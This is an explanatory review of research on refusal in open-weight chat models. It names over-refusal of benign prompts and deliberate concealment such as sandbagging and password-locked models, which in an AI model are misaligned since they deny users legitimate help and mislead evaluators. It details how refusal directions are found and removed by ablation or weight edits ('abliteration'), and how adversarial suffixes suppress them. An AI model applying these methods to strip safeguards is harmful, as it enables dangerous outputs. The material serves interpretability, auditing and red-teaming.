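# Bypassing refusals and eliciting hidden behaviour in small open-weight language models through their internals

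## Refusal, internal activations and access to model weights

A chat model is a language model trained to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Developers also train chat models to refuse certain requests, so a user who asks for help with a weapon or a fraud gets a short apology instead. Many developers publish their models' weights, the billions of numbers that determine how a model turns input into output. Anyone can download, run and edit these open-weight models, whose refusals then depend on numbers stored on the user's own computer.

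Most attempts to bypass a refusal change the wording of the request. Others change the vectors that represent the request, the intermediate results that the model computes from them, or the model's weights. Researchers also use these internal interventions to study how a model represents refusal and whether it holds knowledge that its replies do not show.

### From a request to a reply

Before a chat model receives a user's message, software wraps the message in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn starts and ends, usually followed by a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that a chat model still only continues a sequence of tokens, so without the last marker it may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Formats differ even between two chat models built on the same Mistral-7B base, and the wrong markers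 make a model perform far worse. An experimenter who uses the wrong template may therefore mistake a formatting error for a change in refusal.

A tokenizer then cuts the wrapped text into tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, which are words, pieces of words and markers. For each token the model looks up a fixed vector, the token's embedding. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the residual stream at position $i$ at the start of layer $l$. With $x_i^{(1)} = \mathrm{Embed}(t_i)$, each layer makes two additions:

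$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The equations leave out positional information and the normalisation that rescales the vector before each step. Vectors such as $x_i^{(l)}$ are activations, which the model computes afresh for every input, whereas the weights stay the same. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a Llama-style model with 32 layers and 4,096 entries in each residual stream vector.

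The attention term moves information between positions. It is a sum over several attention heads, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) treats as separate units. In column-vector form, one head adds $\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} W_{OV}\, x_j$ to position $i$. The coefficients $a_{ij}$ sum to one and set how much the head takes from each position up to $i$, while the matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) term works on one position at a time and equals $W_{\mathrm{out}}\, g(W_{\mathrm{in}} \tilde{x}_i)$, where $g$ is a simple nonlinear function. Each entry of $g(W_{\mathrm{in}} \tilde{x}_i)$ is the activation of one neuron, which adds its own fixed vector, a column of $W_{\mathrm{out}}$, in proportion to that activation.

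After the last layer $L$, an unembedding matrix turns $x_n^{(L+1)}$ into one score per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The model generates a refusal in the same way, when the likely tokens form an apology.

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) point out that the residual stream is the sum of the original embedding and all earlier layers' outputs, and that what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. A vector that an experimenter adds halfway through the network is therefore carried forward in the same way as one the model produced. Because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, only the last position has access to the whole input. In most templates, that position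 holds a marker rather than one of the user's words. Arditi and colleagues accordingly take their measurements at the markers after the instruction. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) independently supports that choice. It reports that, in Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and other families, a linear classifier can separate harmful from harmless content much better at the markers that open the assistant's turn than at the tokens of the reply.

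### Features as directions

Nobody assigns meanings to the 4,096 entries, so a researcher looking for a feature such as "this request is harmful" must assume something about how the model represents it. Researchers usually assume the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents features of its input as directions in activation space. The idea of a refusal direction applies this hypothesis to refusal. If $\hat{r}$ is a unit vector along a feature's direction, $\hat{r}^\top x$ measures how much of that feature the activation $x$ contains. Adding a positive multiple of $\hat{r}$ to $x$ raises this number, and subtracting $\hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x$ sets it to zero.

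Its best-known example comes from older work on word vectors, where adding a "male to female" vector to the vector for "king" gives roughly the vector for "queen". This pattern was less consistent than the example suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that one popular set of word vectors solved 75% of such analogies on the original tests but fewer than 30% on a broader benchmark.

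How much the hypothesis claims depends on the version. The strong version says that all the features a network uses are directions, and it is false: language models place the days of the week on a circle, for example. The weak version says that some features are directions, which hardly any result could refute. Lee and colleagues therefore want every claim tied to one model $M$, one location $l$ in it, one feature $f$ and one distribution of inputs $D$. They also separate two claims that the literature often runs together. A feature is linearly *formed* if some linear function of the activations predicts it with an expected error below a stated tolerance:

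$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\ell_f\big(W\,\mathrm{emb}^{(l)}_M(x) + b,\; y_f(x)\big)\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $\mathrm{emb}^{(l)}_M(x)$ is the activation at location $l$ for input $x$, $y_f(x)$ is the feature's true value and $\ell_f$ measures the error. A feature is linearly *used* if changing that representation changes the output in the corresponding way. Only an intervention can show use, because a classifier could predict harmfulness from the activations with perfect accuracy even if the signal played no part in producing the refusal.

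A negative result can also be misleading. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers identified which squares were black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against linearity. When the researchers relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99%. According to the survey, the proofs that training favours linear structure cover only the final layer, while experiments find the clearest directions and the most effective interventions in the middle layers. One study of six behaviours, including refusal, got its best results at layer 15 of 28. The evidence for refusal as a direction is therefore experimental and has to be gathered again for each model.

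### Where refusals come from, and what they leave in place

Training on web text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Developers then post-train it. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) lists the usual methods as fine-tuning on example replies, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and direct preference optimization, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies. When a request is harmful, the example reply or the better reply in the pair is a refusal.

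Researchers measure the effect with two numbers. The refusal rate is the share of test prompts whose response is scored as a refusal. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test prompts whose response is scored as compliant by a judge (a rule, a classifier or another language model). The two rates may not add up to 100%, because a reply can be too garbled or evasive to count as either refusal or compliance.

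Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, gave 100 harmful prompts to three versions of Llama-3.1-8B and counted refusals by looking for refusal phrases at the start of each reply. The base model refused 21% of the prompts, a version with only supervised fine-tuning refused 99%, and Meta's finished chat model refused 98%. So base models sometimes refuse harmful requests, and post-training makes refusal nearly universal, at least for plainly worded requests.

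Disguised requests are harder to stop, and the training method makes a large difference. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models of 8 to 9 billion parameters in three ways and tested them on 420 prompts, most of them wrapped in known jailbreaks. For Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate fell from 65.5% in the base model to 34.3% after ordinary fine-tuning, 6.7% after fine-tuning on written safety reasoning and 1.2% after preference training. Each method also caused over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. On 250 benign prompts that merely look dangerous, the base model refused 6.0%, the fine-tuned model 59.6% and the preference-trained model 34.4%. A low attack success rate can hide a good deal of this. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, found that GPT-OSS-20B complied with none of 200 harmful English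 requests, yet refused 31.8% of benign prompts built on the same sentence patterns in 60 languages. (Human raters agreed that a prompt was benign in only 65% of the cases they checked, so the true figure may be lower.)

None of this training aims to delete what the model learned from the web, and the evidence is that ordinary facts stay where they were. Du and colleagues ran a model on a true statement about a city and its country, ran it again on a false one, and copied a single activation from the first run into the second. If the model's verdict moved from "false" towards "true", that layer and position carried the relevant knowledge. Repeating this for every layer and position mapped where the model stores such facts. The maps for the base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. Activations from the base model also worked when transplanted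 into the chat model, but the reverse often failed, so post-training had added new representations on top of the old ones. The statements were harmless ones about cities, numbers and translations, so applying the result to hazardous knowledge is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

Safety training seems to change mainly the start of the reply. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) compared the output probabilities of aligned Llama and Gemma models with those of their base models and found the biggest differences in the first few tokens. It also found that base models became much safer when forced to begin their replies with a refusal phrase. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that these findings apply to the models and attacks tested and do not establish that all aligned models share one shallow structure.

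### What access to the weights allows

Auditors of AI systems sort access into grades. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines black-box access as being able only to send inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access lets a person read and change the weights and activations. It also includes gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in any internal number. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares a black-box auditor to someone who can crash-test a car, and an auditor with the weights to someone who can also inspect every part. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has white-box access and can intervene at several points.

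| What changes | How | Access | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | A person or program searches for wording that gets an answer | Black-box | One conversation |
| Input embeddings | Vectors that need not match any real token replace or shift the originals | White-box | One run |
| Activations | Code adds or removes a vector while the model generates | White-box | While the code is active |
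| Individual components | Code switches off or rescales chosen neurons or attention heads | White-box | While the code is active, or for good if written into the weights |
| Weights, by direct edit | A formula gives the change, and the edited matrix replaces the old one | White-box | For good, in every copy |
| Weights, by fine-tuning | Further training on examples | White-box, or a developer's fine-tuning service | For good, in every copy |

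A prompt attack has to produce actual text, which is discrete. No token lies halfway between two others, so an algorithm cannot follow a gradient smoothly from one wording to a better one and has to test substitutions. Embeddings and activations are continuous, so attacks on them avoid this difficulty. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, found that their attacks on activations and weights needed less computation than the leading prompt attacks. The two kinds of attack overlap, however, since some of the best prompt attacks on closed models came from running a gradient search on an open model and reusing the resulting text.

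Fine-tuning changes the same weights as a direct edit, but it adjusts them step by step until the model imitates a set of training examples. The kind of edit that Arditi and colleagues introduced needs no gradient-based training and no examples of harmful answers. Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new, which is a problem when the purpose is to find out what the model already knew.

### Refusing, concealing and not knowing

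A model may fail to give a useful answer to a chemistry question for one of three reasons, and the reply "I can't help with that" is consistent with all of them. The model may *refuse*, which means the knowledge is in its weights but it openly declines to give it. It may *conceal*, which means it has the knowledge but gives a wrong or vague answer or claims ignorance. Or it may *not know*, which means the knowledge is not in its weights.

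Concealment is the hardest to notice because it leaves no refusal for a judge to count. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, and a model that does it can have a refusal rate of zero. Researchers build concealment into password-locked models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a password.

Interventions help to tell these conditions apart through elicitation, which means getting a model to show knowledge or behaviour that it has but normally withholds. The answers need to be checked against an answer key, because a model that stops refusing may confidently invent an answer, and a judge that looks only for compliance will count that as a success. Che and colleagues used multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, where guessing scores about 25%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70%. After one form of unlearning, which is training meant to remove specific knowledge,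 it scored 26%, and the best of five prompt attacks raised that only to 28%. Anyone limited to prompts would have concluded that the model no longer knew the material, but the best attack on its internals or weights raised its score to 66%.

The strongest of these attacks were fine-tuning runs, some of them on biology papers, so the models may have learned some of the biology from the papers instead of recovering it. Recovery took 16 training steps or fewer, which is very little for learning a subject from nothing. Attacks that supply no biology, such as fine-tuning on general encyclopedia text, give clearer evidence when they work that the knowledge was already in the model.

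Failing to elicit hidden behaviour proves less than succeeding, because the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst the model can produce. Che and colleagues stress this point, and a better attack may find something worse. General damage to a model can also be mistaken for the removal of specific knowledge. One unlearned model in their comparison never rose above 36% on biology, but its score for ordinary conversation had also fallen, from 0.78 to 0.12.

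### Who uses these methods, and why on small models

Most experiments use models of about 1 to 30 billion parameters, partly because these fit on a single data-centre graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, a 30-billion-parameter model 60 and a 70-billion-parameter model 140. Families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen also offer public weights in the smaller range, often for both the base and chat models, so others can repeat an experiment exactly. Arditi and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion parameters, which is unusual.

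Interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute their outputs, want to understand the mechanism of refusal for its own sake. Auditors want firmer evidence than a list of prompts that happened to go well. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that may flatter its users' political views. If no classifier can recover a user's leaning from the activations, that is better evidence against such flattery than any number of sample conversations. Red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do, need access to the internals because attackers will not limit themselves to prompts once the weights are public. Yet according to Che and colleagues, Meta's reported testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release did not include attacks on activations or weights.

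The remaining users want a model that does not refuse. They don't need to know how to change the weights, because they can download a version that someone else has changed and uploaded. Che and colleagues included one such model in their tests, a Llama-3-8B variant that its maker had fine-tuned to comply even with harmful requests.

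## Finding and removing the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues first looked for a refusal circuit, the particular neurons and attention heads that together make a model refuse a harmful request. Standard methods gave them a rough outline of a circuit but little insight, according to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, an April 2024 post that previewed their paper. They then turned to features, hypothesizing that many different harmful requests produce the same feature in the residual stream, and that this feature keeps the model refusing for the whole reply. If so, erasing the feature should stop the model from refusing harmful requests, and injecting it should make the model refuse harmless ones.

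Other groups had already steered models with directions taken from contrasting prompts. According to the preview post, Zou and colleagues (2023) added a harmfulness direction to the chat model Vicuna 13B, which raised its refusals of harmless requests by 8 percentage points. Rimsky and colleagues (2023) found a refusal direction that changed a model's answers to multiple-choice questions but did not get past its refusals in free text. Neither group had shown that erasing one direction removes refusal in free text.

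### Averages over two sets of prompts

The method needs a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues took the harmful instructions from benchmarks such as AdvBench and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They used 128 prompts from each set to compute candidate directions and 32 others from each to choose among the candidates. They removed any prompt that also appeared in their final tests.

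They ran the model on every training prompt and recorded the residual stream at each layer $l$ and at each template token $i$ after the instruction. Then they averaged the activations for the harmful prompts and for the harmless prompts, and subtracted:

$$\mu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmful}}} x_i^{(l)}(p), \qquad \nu_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmless}}} x_i^{(l)}(p), \qquad r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}.$$

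Researchers call this difference-in-means. Suppose activations had three entries instead of thousands. If the harmful prompts averaged $(4, 3, 1)$ and the harmless ones averaged $(1, -1, 1)$, then $r = (3, 4, 0)$. Its length is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so the unit vector is $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The third entry is zero because its average is the same in both sets.

Averaging smooths out variation within each set, such as the topics of individual prompts, so the difference between the averages keeps whatever separates the two sets on average. That includes harmfulness, but also subject and style, since prompts from a harm benchmark differ from Alpaca's in both. The choice of harmless prompts can matter a good deal. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites an experiment by Petrov in which harmless prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones gave no working refusal direction.

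A post by the research group EleutherAI gives a mathematical reason to use the plain difference $r$ as the direction instead of training a classifier to find one. Suppose the model computes its own version of harmfulness with a linear function $\beta^\top x + \alpha$ of the activation $x$. The researcher does not know $\beta$, and the model's concept may not match the researcher's labels exactly. The proof assumes only that the model's function predicts those labels better than a constant guess would, under any of the usual classification losses. It follows that $\beta^\top r > 0$, so moving an activation along $r$ always increases the function's value.

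No other direction has that guarantee. In the example, moving along $(1, 0, 0)$ can lower the reading, even though the first entry is 3 higher for harmful prompts. If the model uses $\beta = (-1, 1, 0)$, the condition holds, since $\beta^\top r = -3 + 4 = 1$, but adding $(1, 0, 0)$ lowers the reading by 1. The guarantee covers the sign of the change, not its size, and applies only to linear readings. Difference-in-means is therefore a safe choice when $\beta$ is unknown, though not necessarily the most effective one.

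### Choosing one direction

Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and five template tokens after the instruction, so it yields 160 candidate vectors. Many such candidates do not work. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) ran the procedure on newer model families in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. In many models, especially the Qwen2.5 ones, most candidates disrupted harmless replies too much to be usable.

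Arditi and colleagues compared the candidates on the validation prompts without generating full replies. Refusals tend to open with one of a few tokens, such as the "I" of "I cannot". They therefore added up the probability $P$ that the model gives to such tokens as the start of its reply, and converted it to log-odds:

$$\text{refusal metric} = \log\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

The metric is zero when the probability of a refusal-like opening is one half, and positive when it is higher. For each candidate direction, they averaged the metric over the harmful prompts with the direction removed, and over the harmless prompts with it added. To check for side effects, they also compared the model's next-token probabilities $q$ on harmless prompts with the direction removed to the original probabilities $p$, using the KL divergence $\sum_t p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$, which is zero if the probabilities are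 unchanged.

A candidate was kept only if adding it pushed the metric above zero on harmless prompts and removing it left the KL divergence small. Candidates from the last fifth of the layers were also excluded. A direction that close to the output may encode little more than the word "I", and suppressing it would then change how the model phrases a refusal but not whether it refuses. The final choice was the remaining candidate whose removal lowered the metric most on harmful prompts. For Llama-3-8B, this was a vector from layer 12 of 32, taken at the marker that closes the user's turn, though for most models the best vector came from the last template token.

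In the preview post, the team chose each direction only for its power to stop refusals and found that it also induced them, which was a real test of the second prediction. In the paper, a direction also had to induce refusals to be chosen. The paper's final tests show that both effects carry over to new prompts, but because of this selection they are weaker evidence that the two effects naturally go together.

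### Adding and removing the direction

To induce refusal, Arditi and colleagues add the vector to the residual stream at the layer it came from, at every token position:

$$x' = x + r.$$

This operation is called activation addition. The vector's length sets the strength. In the example, adding $r$ moves the harmless average $(1, -1, 1)$ to the harmful average $(4, 3, 1)$.

To stop refusal, they use directional ablation, which subtracts an activation's component along the direction:

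$$x' = x - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top x.$$

If $\hat{r} = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$, the activation $x = (5, 5, 2)$ has a component of $\hat{r}^\top x = 0.6 \cdot 5 + 0.8 \cdot 5 = 7$ along $\hat{r}$. Subtracting $7\hat{r} = (4.2, 5.6, 0)$ leaves $x' = (0.8, -0.6, 2)$. The new component is $0.6 \cdot 0.8 - 0.8 \cdot 0.6 = 0$, and the third entry is unchanged. Ablation removes the whole component, whatever its size, so it needs no strength setting, but it can only switch a feature off and cannot turn it down partway.

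The harmful average has a component of 4.8 along $\hat{r}$ and the harmless one has $-0.2$. Ablation removes both components, so both averages become $(1.12, -0.84, 1)$. EleutherAI cites its own proof that neutralising the difference-in-means direction is both necessary and sufficient to erase everything a linear function could use to predict a two-way label. That result applies to the layer and token position where the averages were taken. Arditi and colleagues ablate the same $\hat{r}$ at every layer and every token position, after each attention step and each MLP step, so that no later layer can write it back. They had to find out by experiment whether one vector from one layer would work for all the others.

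Zero is also a somewhat arbitrary choice. In the example, it is close to the harmless average of $-0.2$, but if the harmless prompts had averaged 3, ablation would have moved activations to a value typical of neither harmful nor harmless prompts. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes this objection and reports that ablation made one model, Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, produce nonsense.

### The same removal as a weight edit

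Arditi and colleagues found that they could get the same result as ablating activations by changing the weights once. Every vector in the residual stream comes from a small number of matrices: the embedding matrix, the output matrix of each attention layer and the output matrix of each MLP. (Some older architectures add a matrix for token positions.) If none of these matrices can write along $\hat{r}$, the direction never appears. So they replace each such matrix, with its outputs as column vectors, by

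$$W'_{\text{out}} = W_{\text{out}} - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top W_{\text{out}}.$$

They call this weight orthogonalization because every column of the new matrix is orthogonal to $\hat{r}$. If a layer also adds a constant bias vector, that vector must also be made orthogonal to $\hat{r}$.

To see why the two methods agree, compare an unedited model under activation ablation with an edited model running normally. Both start from the same residual stream, since removing $\hat{r}$ from an embedding after looking it up gives the same vector as removing it from the embedding matrix beforehand. Now suppose that the two streams still agree just before some attention layer or MLP, and that their common value $x$ has no component along $\hat{r}$. The layer receives the same input in both models and computes the same intermediate vector $z$, so the unedited layer adds $W_{\text{out}} z$. Ablating the sum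 gives

$$\big(x + W_{\text{out}}z\big) - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top\big(x + W_{\text{out}}z\big) = x + W_{\text{out}}z - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top W_{\text{out}}z = x + W'_{\text{out}}z,$$

because $\hat{r}^\top x = 0$. The right-hand side is what the edited model computes. The streams therefore agree after this layer too, again with no component along $\hat{r}$, and the argument repeats up to the output.

For example, suppose the stream holds $(0.8, -0.6, 2)$ and a layer writes $(1, 2, 1)$. Their sum is $(1.8, 1.4, 3)$. Ablation removes its component along $\hat{r}$, which is 2.2, and leaves $(0.48, -0.36, 3)$. The edited layer writes $(-0.32, 0.24, 1)$ instead, and adding this to the stream gives the same result.

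The proof assumes that each layer's output goes directly into the residual stream. Some newer architectures normalise the output first, which can rescale its entries by different amounts, so a vector orthogonal to $\hat{r}$ may not stay orthogonal. Young notes that in such models part of the ablated direction still reaches the residual stream.

This edit is the original form of abliteration, which removes refusal by editing a model's weights without ordinary fine-tuning. It spread quickly. The project's supervisor later commented under the preview post that about 5,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face had "abliterated" in their names.

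### Tests on 13 chat models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 chat models from five families: Qwen (1.8, 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters), Yi (6 and 34 billion), Gemma (2 and 7 billion), Llama 2 (7, 13 and 70 billion) and Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion). Some developers taught refusal by fine-tuning on examples, and others by training on preferences.

The first test used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, covering ten categories such as fraud, malware and physical harm. The team counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a typical refusal phrase, and separately used Llama Guard 2, Meta's safety classifier, to judge whether its content was unsafe. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all the requests. With the direction ablated, refusals fell steeply across the 13 models and unsafe replies became common. The team then added $r$ at a single layer and gave the models 100 harmless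 Alpaca instructions. The models began to refuse these instructions, which they normally answer.

To compare the method with other attacks, the team ran the weight-edited Llama 2 and Qwen models on 159 requests from HarmBench, a benchmark with its own judge. Each model kept the same edit for all requests. On the Qwen models, the edit did about as well as a well-known attack that searches for a new adversarial suffix, a string of mostly meaningless text, for each request. The results for Llama 2 depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the conversation.

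| Model | Attack success with default system prompt | Without system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The 4.4-point gap for Qwen 7B is seven requests out of 159, whereas the system prompt turned 91 successes into failures for Llama-2 7B. Llama 2's default prompt tells the model at length to avoid harmful and unethical content, while Qwen's says only that it is a helpful assistant. The table doesn't show how much of the difference comes from this wording and how much from how closely each model family follows a system prompt.

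Either way, erasing the direction left something in Llama 2 that still kept it from complying. This suggests that an edited model may still follow an explicit instruction to decline, even though it no longer declines by default. The preview post summarises an earlier study that fits this reading. Zheng and colleagues (2024) found that safety-minded system prompts barely change how harmful and harmless requests separate inside a model. The prompts shift activations in a different direction that affects refusal more directly.

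The 13 models all date from 2024 or earlier. Across five pairs of older and newer models, Young found that after direction-based removal, the newer model's refusal rate was between 1 percentage point lower and 37 points higher than the older one's.

The finding also holds in Falcon-Mamba, a state-space model, which has no attention and carries information forward in a running summary of the text. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 41.5% after ablating the model's own refusal direction, compared with 9.0% after ablating a random one. The paper also transfers refusal directions from a Llama and a Mistral model, using a rotation to align the activation spaces. Ablating these directions in Falcon-Mamba gave success rates of 44.0% and 45.0%. All the replies were coherent, so the effect did not come from general damage to the model.

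### What necessity and sufficiency mean here

Ablation tests whether the direction is necessary for refusal, by checking whether refusals disappear when it is removed, and addition tests whether it is sufficient, by checking whether the model refuses harmless requests when the vector is added. The preview post also reports that the direction along which activations vary most separates harmful from harmless prompts by itself, and that this direction coincides with the difference in means from a certain layer onward. The post calls this strong evidence for a one-dimensional representation, but the pattern alone shows only that the feature is represented linearly, not that the model uses it.

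*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with refusal as its running example, examines what these interventions can establish. It sorts claims into three levels. The first is an association, such as an activation predicting refusal. The second is an effect of intervention, such as a change in the refusal rate over a set of prompts when the activation is changed. The third is a counterfactual, which is a claim that a particular prompt would have had a different outcome if one thing had been different and everything else had stayed fixed. Ablation and addition establish effects of intervention. They show that the direction is a "control handle", which an experimenter can use to turn refusal up or down under the conditions tested. They do not show that it is the only handle, that it represents a single concept, or that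 it will work on a new kind of prompt.

The refusal direction is strictly necessary for refusing a given input only if the model would not refuse that input without it. In Llama 2, ablating the direction removed most refusals when there was no system prompt, but with a system prompt the model usually still did not comply. The claim that refusal needs this direction therefore holds on average for prompts without a system prompt, but not as a general rule for the model.

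Similarly, showing that adding a vector is sufficient to trigger refusal does not show that the same vector triggers it when the model reads a harmful request. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how such an intervention can mislead. A direction may combine a part that varies with the input but does not affect the output with another part that could affect the output but is normally dormant. Changing activations along the combined direction can then alter the model's behaviour by moving the dormant part, which the model does not ordinarily use. One check is to remove the part that does not affect the output and repeat the intervention with what remains. If the effect is about as strong as before, the original result is unlikely to be misleading in this way.

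A successful edit is also little evidence that a behaviour is located where the edit was made. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) took a 7-billion-parameter model with 1,024 attention heads and picked the 16 whose activations best predicted whether an answer was true. Adding difference-in-means vectors at these heads made the model more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. But when they used training to find the best possible edit for each set, the random heads often did just as well. Of 24 single heads picked at random, five were each enough on their own.

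This is weaker evidence against Arditi and colleagues than it may seem. Wang and Veitch trained their edits to produce the desired behaviour, and such training can find edits that work at many locations in the model. Difference-in-means involves no such training. It subtracts one average from another, and the only search is among at most a few hundred candidates. The random-direction control in the state-space model also shows that removing an arbitrary direction is not enough. Wang and Veitch's experiment does count against calling the vector the place where refusal is stored. Wollschläger and colleagues used gradient-based training to find several other directions that also control refusal.

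It is also unclear what the vector represents. The preview post says that "refusal direction" is only a convenient name, and that the vector may represent harm, danger or something that matches no human concept. The work doesn't explain how the model computes the direction from the text of a request, or how later layers turn it into a refusal. When Arditi and colleagues measured the chat models' directions in the corresponding base models, harmful prompts already activated them more strongly than harmless ones. Post-training therefore seems to have connected refusal to an existing signal, which agrees with Du and colleagues' finding that chat models build on the representations of their base models.

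### How adversarial suffixes affect the direction

If refusal depends on the direction, a prompt that gets past refusal might work by suppressing that direction. Arditi and colleagues tested this on Qwen 1.8B with one adversarial suffix that makes the model comply with many harmful requests. They compared the same requests with no suffix, a random suffix of equal length and the adversarial suffix. At the last token before the reply, the adversarial suffix reduced activation along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while activation stayed high with the random suffix.

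With the adversarial suffix in place, the attention heads that normally write most strongly along the refusal direction wrote far less along it, and their attention moved from the request to the suffix.

The team studied only one suffix on one small model. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) later found a similar pattern in suffixes for Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. The suffix dominates the information reaching the final template tokens and displaces information from the instruction.

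According to the preview post, Zou and colleagues had earlier found that their harmfulness directions in Vicuna 13B still correctly classified requests as harmful or harmless when a jailbreak suffix was added, even though the model refused less often. The vector that Arditi and colleagues removed may therefore be more closely tied to the decision to refuse than to the recognition of harm.

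## Is refusal a single direction?

Arditi and colleagues showed that one direction can switch refusal on and off. Their paper's title makes the stronger claim that a single direction mediates refusal, which later work disputes. *The Geometry of Refusal* (Ratnakar, 2026) still describes one steerable "safety axis", but other researchers argue that this axis mixes the recognition of harm with the decision to refuse, that it is one of many directions that work, or that models have different directions for different reasons to refuse.

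### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) reports that chat models refuse far fewer harmful requests without the template tokens that normally follow the instruction. The last instruction token and the last template token can both attend to the whole request, so the paper examines what changes between them.

Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so most prompts can't show whether a model's activations reflect harmfulness or refusal. To separate the two, Zhao and colleagues examined harmful requests that the model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. At the last token of the instruction, the activations for an answered harmful request lay closer to those of other harmful requests, but at the last template token they lay closer to those of other answered requests. The earlier position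 therefore tracks harmfulness, and the later one tracks whether the model is about to refuse. Jailbreak prompts lowered the refusal signal, but for some of them the harmfulness signal stayed strong.

A difference in means at the last instruction token gives a harmfulness direction. Adding it to harmless requests makes models refuse them, as adding the refusal direction does, so refusals alone don't distinguish the two directions. The team therefore appended a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm and allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request flipped the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

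A reader of the post introducing *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* pointed out that "No" answers the question, whereas a real refusal would decline to answer it. Zhao replied that the refusal direction may simply elicit words that the model uses to refuse. That possibility weakens half of the test, because pushing the model towards negative words would produce "No" whether or not its judgement of the request had changed.

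The other half holds only in some models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) repeated the test in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, and the harmfulness direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B it flipped 23% at first, but none in a stricter run that compared it with random directions of equal length. The geometric separation seems to hold more widely. In GPT-OSS-20B the two directions have a cosine of 0.16 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). *HARC* (2026) found that they were furthest apart in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and it found a similar structure in five model families.

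Reblitz-Richardson also tested what information OLMo-3-7B uses to decide whether to refuse, with 42 pairs of closely matched harmful and harmless requests. The experiment copied activations from one request into its partner, but only the part along a chosen number of moral directions, and measured what share of the full effect carried over. For the model's moral judgements, the share rose from 5% with one direction to 66% with sixteen. For refusal, it levelled off at about a quarter after three directions, while the harmfulness direction alone carried over a third.

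Refusal in OLMo-3 seems to depend on a narrow harm signal rather than on most of the moral content that the model represents, although the sample was too small to firmly establish the gap between the two shares. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shares were 0.85 for refusal and 0.79 for moral judgement, so its refusals depend on much broader content.

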